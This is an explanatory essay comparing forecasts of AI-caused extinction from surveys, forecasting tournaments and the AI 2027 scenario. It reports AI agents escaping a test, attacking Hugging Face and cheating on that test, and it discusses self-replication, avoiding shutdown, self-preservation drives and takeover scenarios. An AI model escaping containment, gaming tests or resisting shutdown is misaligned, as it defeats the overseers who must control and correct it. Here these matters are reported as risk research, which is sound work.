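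A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith says he considers only one kind of AI catastrophe, so his 5 percent was a minimum for his overall probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070.

He avoids part of the problem by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises, and he discusses the risks of multi-step arguments in an appendix. A forecaster can also compare the product with a direct estimate of the whole event. If the two differ, the direct estimate isn't necessarily better, because people often find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though each added detail makes the story less likely.

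Splitting a forecast into parts can also raise the estimate. Suppose that avoiding catastrophe required six safeguards to work, and a forecaster gave each an 80 percent chance. The probability of catastrophe would be 74 percent. In the table, six steps towards catastrophe with the same 80 percent chance each give a probability of 26 percent.

The number of steps is partly a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument but adds a separate claim that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training. Adding a step like this should leave the overall probability unchanged, because a forecaster who assumes it is true should find the next step more likely. If the forecaster gives the new step 80 percent but forgets to adjust the rest, an overall probability of 5 percent drops to 4 percent.

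### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked some of its 2,778 survey respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that 68 percent of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

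The more recent median of 10 percent comes from the fourth survey, which took place in December 2024. AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median had doubled since 2023, but the average had risen by only about 2 percentage points.

A small change in opinion, or in who replied, could have doubled the median from 5 to 10 percent, because people tend to answer with round numbers such as 1, 5 or 10. If the share answering 10 or more rises from 49 to 51 percent and most of the others say 5, the median can jump from 5 to 10. The median only just reached 10 in the fourth survey. According to Portfolio, 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent when AI Impacts combined the three versions of its extinction question.

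According to figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents put the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more.

Researchers were just as divided about how fast AI should develop. When asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. They agreed more about AI safety research, which 72 percent wanted to increase. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Concern may have grown, but the two surveys offered different choices, so comparing them can't show how much opinion has changed.

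### Effects of wording

Researchers' dates for machines doing every task and for machines doing every occupation are 56 years apart, and the gap was wider in earlier surveys. The table shows the years by which respondents to each survey gave these milestones a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
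| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast dates for automating all occupations are later than those for automating all tasks. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The time firms take to adopt AI, which Sarma and colleagues offered as an explanation, shouldn't matter, because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* quotes an instruction to respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the 2023 questions were nearly identical. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction. Others may have thought of particular jobs, such as surgeon or priest, that seem harder to automate than an abstract list of tasks.

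The forecast date depends heavily on which survey question is used. AI Impacts reported the 2022 forecast for human-level AI as 2059, without including the answers about occupations. Using only those answers would have put the date more than a century later. Both dates also assume that science continues without major disruption, so a researcher who expects a world war in the 2030s could still answer 2042.

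AI Impacts asked about the risk of extinction in three versions, and each respondent saw only one. The first asked about future AI advances in general, with no time limit. The second covered only the next 100 years, and the third covered only catastrophes that happen because humans can't control advanced AI. Each of the narrower events is part of the general one, so a person can't consistently think either is more likely than the general event. But different people answered each version, so the average probability could be higher for a narrower event even if every respondent was consistent.

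In the fourth survey, answers to the general question averaged 18.3 percent, and answers to all three versions combined averaged 18.2 percent. The difference in wording therefore had little effect, unless one version raised the answers and another lowered them by about as much.

When researchers asked over 4,000 AI experts an open question about their concerns, only 3 percent named existential risk as the main one, Portfolio reports. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a person can think extinction has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something that seems almost certain. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, while 46 percent were that concerned about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

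Journalists can also misstate what a survey asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes January 2024 headlines saying that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure also covered permanent disempowerment, so researchers may have thought extinction alone was less likely.

### Who replies

For the fourth survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, compared with 15 percent in the 2023 survey. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

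People who worry about AI may be more willing to complete a survey about its future. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that many researchers aren't very concerned about the risks and may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts checked the 2023 survey for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the characteristics it could compare, but it can't rule out that the more worried people within each group were more likely to reply.

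If researchers who give catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance were twice as likely to reply to the survey as everyone else, their true share would be 34 percent, compared with 51 percent among respondents. If they were five times as likely to reply, it would be 17 percent. The true median could therefore be well below 10 percent, but concern about catastrophe would be rare among AI researchers only if the response bias were extreme.

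Self-selection can have very large effects in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, using an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' average in 2023. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, so few people would treat them as typical. The interviews with laboratory staff that SMARTmania describes have a similar problem, because the organisers approached people through their own contacts, and safety teams are over-represented.

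The AI Impacts sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which could bias its results. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and those at universities were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. If company researchers generally expect faster progress, including too few of them may make the survey's dates too late. The effect on its probabilities of catastrophe is less clear, because a person can expect rapid progress and expect it to go well.

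### Skill at forecasting AI

Even a representative survey would show only what AI researchers believe. Breezy Scroll quotes Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University as saying that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record". It also mentions a 2012 study that found experts' long-term predictions about AI were no more accurate than those of non-experts.

The AI Impacts surveys give some support to this criticism. In 2016, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2061. That date moved only two years earlier by 2022, another twelve in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and another five in 2024. If researchers had been judging the pace of progress well, new evidence should have made their forecasts later about as often as earlier. All three revisions were toward earlier dates, which suggests that researchers had been underestimating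 AI. But there were only three revisions, and different people answered each survey.

Experts disagree so widely on some questions that many of them must be wrong. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, the Navier-Stokes problem. If mathematicians accept it, AI will have solved a Millennium Prize Problem about fourteen years before the deadline. That would count in favour of the experts who gave high probabilities, but a single result can't show that they are well calibrated.

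People who underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate its dangers. Faster progress leaves less time to solve safety problems, but it might also provide better tools for solving them.

Expertise in AI also helps more in judging some of Carlsmith's premises than others. AI researchers are well placed to judge what systems will be able to do and how hard it is to give them the right goals, but they have no special knowledge of how companies and governments would respond to a $1 trillion disaster, or whether rival countries would agree to shut down a profitable technology. Superforecasters, who have more practice with such political questions, give much lower probabilities of extinction.

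### Why AI experts disagree

Field (2025) investigated the causes of these differences in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, and the rest included doctoral students, some of his professional contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge.

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows each group's average ratings for six of them.

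| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
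| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Field found that people who agreed with one of the first four statements tended to agree with the others he linked to it, and he describes two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, like other software, that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species, that will try to preserve itself. The first group also wanted AGI sooner.

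The evidence that these opinions are correlated is stronger than the evidence that experts form two separate camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one belief accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Academics' average answers were also close to the middle of the scale. Forty-three percent thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. Many experts probably hold views between the two clusters.

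On average, safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, but they much more strongly rejected the idea that people could always turn it off. In Carlsmith's terms, the groups may disagree more about whether people could stop AI than about whether it will seek power. This is tentative, because the paper's percentages and averages are consistent with a group of only seven or eight safety researchers.

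### Familiarity with safety research

Field also asked how well participants knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. In the table, "unfamiliar" means that a participant had never heard of the idea or had heard of it but knew nothing more.

| Idea | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (giving AI systems the goals people intend) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) | 58% |
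| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly) | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |

The paper's summary says that only 21 percent of participants had heard of instrumental convergence, which contradicts the table, where 37 percent knew at least a little about it. By either figure, most participants didn't know the usual name for the idea at the centre of Carlsmith's argument.

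The least concerned participants were the least familiar with safety ideas. Field therefore suggests that safety researchers begin by explaining their basic concepts. If unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, such explanations could change many minds.

But concern may lead to familiarity instead. Researchers who already fear that AI could escape human control have more reason to read about it than those who find the idea absurd. Field's recruitment method could also have strengthened the connection, because most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, and people who apply for such a fellowship are usually both worried about AI and familiar with the literature. Friends and colleagues may matter too, since somebody who works among safety researchers will pick up their vocabulary and perhaps their opinions.

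An expert can also know an idea without recognising the term for it. Empirical risk minimization means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the available data. Many machine-learning researchers do this every day, yet 43 percent of these experts were unfamiliar with the term. Some of those who didn't recognise "instrumental convergence" may likewise have heard and rejected the argument that an AI system would resist being switched off.

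To separate cause from effect, researchers would need to teach the arguments to a random selection of experts and see whether their views changed more than other people's. Field included a small experiment in which participants read one of four short texts, three of them about technological dangers. With fewer than thirty people per text, it could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, and people learn much less from a short text than from months of study. A better experiment would give many more people a longer course covering the best arguments for and against concern, then ask for their probabilities again a year later. If their estimates moved closer together, lack of familiarity would explain part of the disagreement, but if they stayed as far apart as before, the experts would be disagreeing about the arguments themselves.

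## Forecasters and AI experts on the risk of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that come close to this experiment. Each brought together people who disagreed about the chance of AI destroying humanity, gave them weeks or months to exchange arguments, and then checked whether their probabilities had changed. Neither project assigned people to arguments at random, but the participants spent far more time on the arguments than the experts in Field's study did.

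### The 2022 tournament

The first project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. They answered questions about the next few years, 2050 and 2100. According to a summary the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar, participants worked in teams to refine their own forecasts over four stages. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments.

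The institute gave prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. Forecasts that reach as far as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for questions about the years after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who came closest scored highest. The hope is that people who understand the evidence well can also predict what other informed people will conclude from it.

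The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median forecasts of the 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts who answered these questions.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
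| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4 percent, nearly twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

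The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, so part of the disagreement is probably about how fragile humanity is in general.

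Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster. Among AI experts in the top fifth, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24 percent rather than 3 percent. This is weak evidence for the lower figure because the top fifth included only five AI experts. Superforecasters also scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts together, so their high scores may partly reflect how well they know their colleagues.

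The answers may also depend on how researchers ask for small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the institute's announcement, and an employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought it mattered less for the tournament, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a small part of such an effect would considerably change the superforecasters' estimate of 0.0001 percent for 2030.

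The two groups disagreed less about priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share.

### Four months without agreement

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce estimates that both groups could accept. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had a financial incentive to share their best arguments.

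They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. In support of this, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

The first of these findings has a more innocent explanation. Somebody who expects danger only from AI far more capable than today's would also make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's concern is harder to explain that way, and it suggests some participants had mostly talked to people who agreed with them. But superforecasters had just as little reason to fear embarrassment over a forecast for 2100, so the theory is no reason to prefer their estimates.

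Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one said that teams were made up of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another said he had never known people to change their minds in written comment threads and wished he could have called the others. A reader noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

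The experts were not typical of their professions either. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He also suspected that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while answering dozens of other questions.

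### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned well-known tests of AI. Three were about MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

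| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI won it in 2025.

The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high on each question. All four results had much the same cause, which was that language models improved faster than most people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Together they favour the view that experts understood AI progress better by something like 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would treat the results as independent.

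Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is roughly the difference between ranking 50th and 43rd out of 100 and could easily be due to chance. The two main groups both did far better than educated members of the public.

The experts lost some of their advantage on climate technology, where they were too optimistic. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Different experts may have answered the AI and climate questions. Still, the pattern suggests that experts generally expected faster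 technical progress than superforecasters did, which proved right for AI and wrong for climate technology. Some of their success on AI may therefore come from general optimism about technology rather than knowledge of AI.

Individually, even skilled forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur. Combining forecasts helped more than choosing the right kind of forecaster, since the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

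The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of each risk by 2100. Big Think reports that it will take 10 to 20 years before researchers can begin to say whether forecasters who are accurate in the short run are also accurate in the long run.

Even then, nobody will be able to score the extinction forecasts directly. The median AI expert gave a 97 percent chance that AI would not cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 99.6 percent. If humanity survives, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability only 1.03 times as high as the experts did. Survival until 2100 would therefore be weaker evidence about which group was right on extinction than one Olympiad medal already is about which group understands AI progress.

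### What faster progress does to the estimates

A forecaster who underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks may also have underestimated how soon dangerous AI will exist. But the chance of extinction also depends on what happens after that, and a test of mathematical skill gives little information about it.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the economy as profoundly. The table compares the answers with the same people's overall forecasts, as Hadshar reports them.

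| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, overall | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

These answers give a rough idea of how much the superforecasters' mistake about AI progress could matter. If they became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate for 2100 would rise from 0.225 percent to about 1 percent, which is still half of what the AI experts gave without being certain of AGI. If the experts became certain too, their estimate would still be six times the superforecasters'.

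The true effect could be somewhat larger. If AGI arrived in 2030 instead of 2065, there would be 35 more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong, and there might be less time to prepare. The superforecasters' estimate of 3 percent by 2200 suggests that they thought extra time mattered, but the follow-up questions didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction, so some of the increase by 2200 may come from other threats.

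Superforecasters rely heavily on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which made their forecasts of AI benchmark results too cautious. Their low extinction estimates are a little less trustworthy if the same assumption produced them.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in November 2025, defined an AI catastrophe almost exactly as the tournament did. The panel's experts gave the median forecasts quoted earlier, 10 percent by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow, so they think the speed of progress this decade affects the danger a great deal. Even their forecast for rapid progress is slightly below the 12 percent that the tournament's AI experts gave overall. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the panel has different members from the tournament.

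The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he has, the experts will again have been more accurate about AI capability, but this would not settle whether they were also right about extinction.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

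The institute designed its second project partly to answer critics who thought the tournament's participants had never properly understood one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must show they can describe each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would change their minds. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

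The sceptical camp consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The concerned camp consisted of eleven AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with people who work on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and the two summarised each other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

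They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which was defined more narrowly than usual. The term covered only human extinction or a collapse of civilisation that kept the world population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of living people would not count.

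| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic still gave a lower risk of extinction than the least worried member of the concerned group. Forecasts changed only slightly, and the changes had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Another moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people would survive. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the sceptics' average fell slightly.

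The sceptics also thought AI was unlikely to kill most of humanity, so their low forecasts for extinction didn't rest only on the idea that a few people would survive in remote places. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median sceptic gave 1 percent, about ten times the sceptics' forecast for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant gave 32 percent.

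By the end, both camps could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics had learned the arguments for concern in detail and barely changed their views, which counts against the idea that sceptics are unconcerned only because they don't know the arguments. But the group was small and its members had already taken a position. A typical machine-learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence might react differently.

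### How to score a crux

The participants' main job was to find cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their probability of catastrophe by 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent around ten minutes each on 33 of the best and about an hour each on four.

For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. Their forecast if it didn't happen follows from these two numbers, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to the forecast they hold now:

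forecast now = P(event) × forecast if it happens + P(no event) × forecast if it doesn't

Rosenberg and colleagues give these examples of a fairly good crux for each camp:

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

The researchers called a crux's score its value of information and compared it with the value of asking an oracle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. At least half of the people in each camp had a crux worth 5 to 10 percent as much as the oracle's answer.

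An alarming event can be a poor crux if it is so unlikely that someone who waits for it will probably learn very little. Suppose a person's forecast is 25 percent and would rise to 90 percent after an event with a 1 percent chance of happening. The event probably won't happen, and the forecast will then fall only to 24.3 percent. The researchers call such events red flags because they would be extremely important if they happened.

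The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people's forecasts would be, on average, once they knew the answer to a question. A high score is hard to achieve. In an invented example, a concerned forecaster gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance and a sceptic gives it 0.5 percent, a gap of 24.5 percentage points.

| | Concerned forecast | Sceptical forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
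| **Both give the event a 50% chance** | | | |
| It happens | 40% | 1% | 39 points |
| It doesn't | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| **The concerned forecaster gives it 90%, the sceptic 10%** | | | |
| It happens | 27.5% | 5% | 22.5 points |
| It doesn't | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5 points |

In the first case, the average gap afterwards is still 24.5 points. The answer matters a lot to the concerned forecaster, but it is as likely to drive the two apart as to bring them together. In the second case, if we give the event a 50 percent chance, midway between their estimates, the average gap falls to 12.5 points. So a crux can narrow a disagreement on average only if the two also disagree about how likely the event is.

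The project's results were much closer to the first case. One of its best cruxes for narrowing the gap was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. For the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce a gap of 22.7 points by about 1.2 points on average, or 5 percent.

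In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute says that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find any single question that would bring them much closer, because otherwise they would already disagree less. The tournament's results had suggested the same, since experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the near future but disagreed about extinction. Several related results together might narrow the gap more than any one of them, but the researchers didn't ask how the cruxes were connected.

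### Which cruxes already have evidence

The METR crux mattered to both camps for different reasons. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments about power-seeking AI but said they would take a real demonstration seriously. Concerned participants mostly expected such abilities to appear, so years of progress without those abilities would reassure them.

The best evidence so far is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Breaking into other computers is part of the crux, but the attack doesn't settle the question because it didn't show that an AI system can spread to new machines, pay for them and evade people who try to switch it off. If the sceptics meant what they said in 2023, the incident should have raised their estimates somewhat, but a large increase would probably have to wait until someone demonstrates the other abilities.

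The same incident bears on another of the sceptics' strongest cruxes, whether AI would show harmful power-seeking behaviour. Again the evidence is partial, since the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. The sceptics' other leading cruxes concerned lethal technologies, while the concerned camp's were mostly about progress in AI alignment. Because the camps were uncertain about different things, an answer that changed one camp's view would often not change the other's.

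Participants would also learn a lot from seeing whether people they respect had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because such a change would signal important new information, although social pressure might play a part. The median in the AI Impacts surveys doubled, which is some evidence that researchers are growing more concerned, but few of those researchers are the peers either camp had in mind.

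Evidence has accumulated fastest on AI's near-term economic effects and on many of its capabilities, but neither camp found these very informative about the risk of extinction. A sceptic who expects AI to become very capable without killing everyone has little reason to worry more when it wins a mathematics medal. Higher unemployment or faster productivity growth would also give either camp little reason to change its estimate of the risk. The disputes over jobs and growth could therefore end without the two camps moving closer to agreement on extinction.

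### The next thousand years

The camps were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population because of misaligned AI, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The median concerned participant gave a 40 percent chance that at least one would happen, and the median sceptic gave 30 percent.

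The sceptics' low estimate for this century is roughly consistent with their high estimate for the next thousand years. If a 30 percent risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, the chance of a bad outcome by 2100 would be a little under 3 percent. The sceptics' figures of 1 percent for mass death and 0.12 percent for existential catastrophe should be lower than that, because they cover only the worst outcomes. Forecasters who give similar totals may still agree less than they appear to, since one may be thinking of extinction and another of widespread misery.

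Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, though both camps expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. The median probability they gave was 90 percent among sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

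They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how well society would respond, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Forecasters had already debated the last question in the tournament. Those with low estimates of extinction risk argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the enormous effort of reaching them. Those with high estimates replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or technologies nobody has invented yet, and that it might need to succeed only once.

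Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within a few decades very unlikely. Concerned participants began from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents.

Neither base rate is very reliable. The assumption of slow change has already led superforecasters to underestimate AI. The comparison with other species is also weaker than it first appears, because many species survived the arrival of humans. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after looking more closely at how many had died out. The comparison also holds only if AI will compete with people as an independent species would, which is a large part of what the two camps disagree about.

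The camps also differed in how far they trusted long theoretical arguments. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that this follows from their positions. Sceptics can point out that nothing like AI extinction has ever happened, while people who expect it must explain why the future will differ from the past, which usually takes several steps. Another reader agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when they are necessary, and that the failure of the argument for extinction to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a strong sign that it is too weak.

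The second reader has a point, but assumes that survival is the default and that only extinction needs an argument. The concerned camp began the summary of its position by claiming that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. On that view, the sceptics are making the argument with more steps, because they must believe that each safeguard will hold.

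## AI 2027 and AI as normal technology

Two accounts published in April 2025 describe what the worried and the sceptical expect. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kills nearly everyone in 2030. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to change the world over decades.

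### The scenario in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote AI 2027 with co-authors including the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from over 100 people. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind.

The chain of events starts with programming. OpenBrain trains AI agents to write code and run experiments, then uses them in its own research to develop better agents sooner. AI 2027 expresses this speedup as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

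| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Speed up coding under close supervision | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Run experiments almost as well as the top engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Do all coding better and faster than the best programmer | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Outperform every person at AI research | 50 |

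In the AI 2027 scenario, AI is far better than the best human at every cognitive task by December 2027. To set dates for the later steps, AI 2027 estimates how long each would take people alone, then shortens that time to account for AI's help. A step that would take people five years takes six months if AI makes progress 10 times faster. AI 2027 says the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

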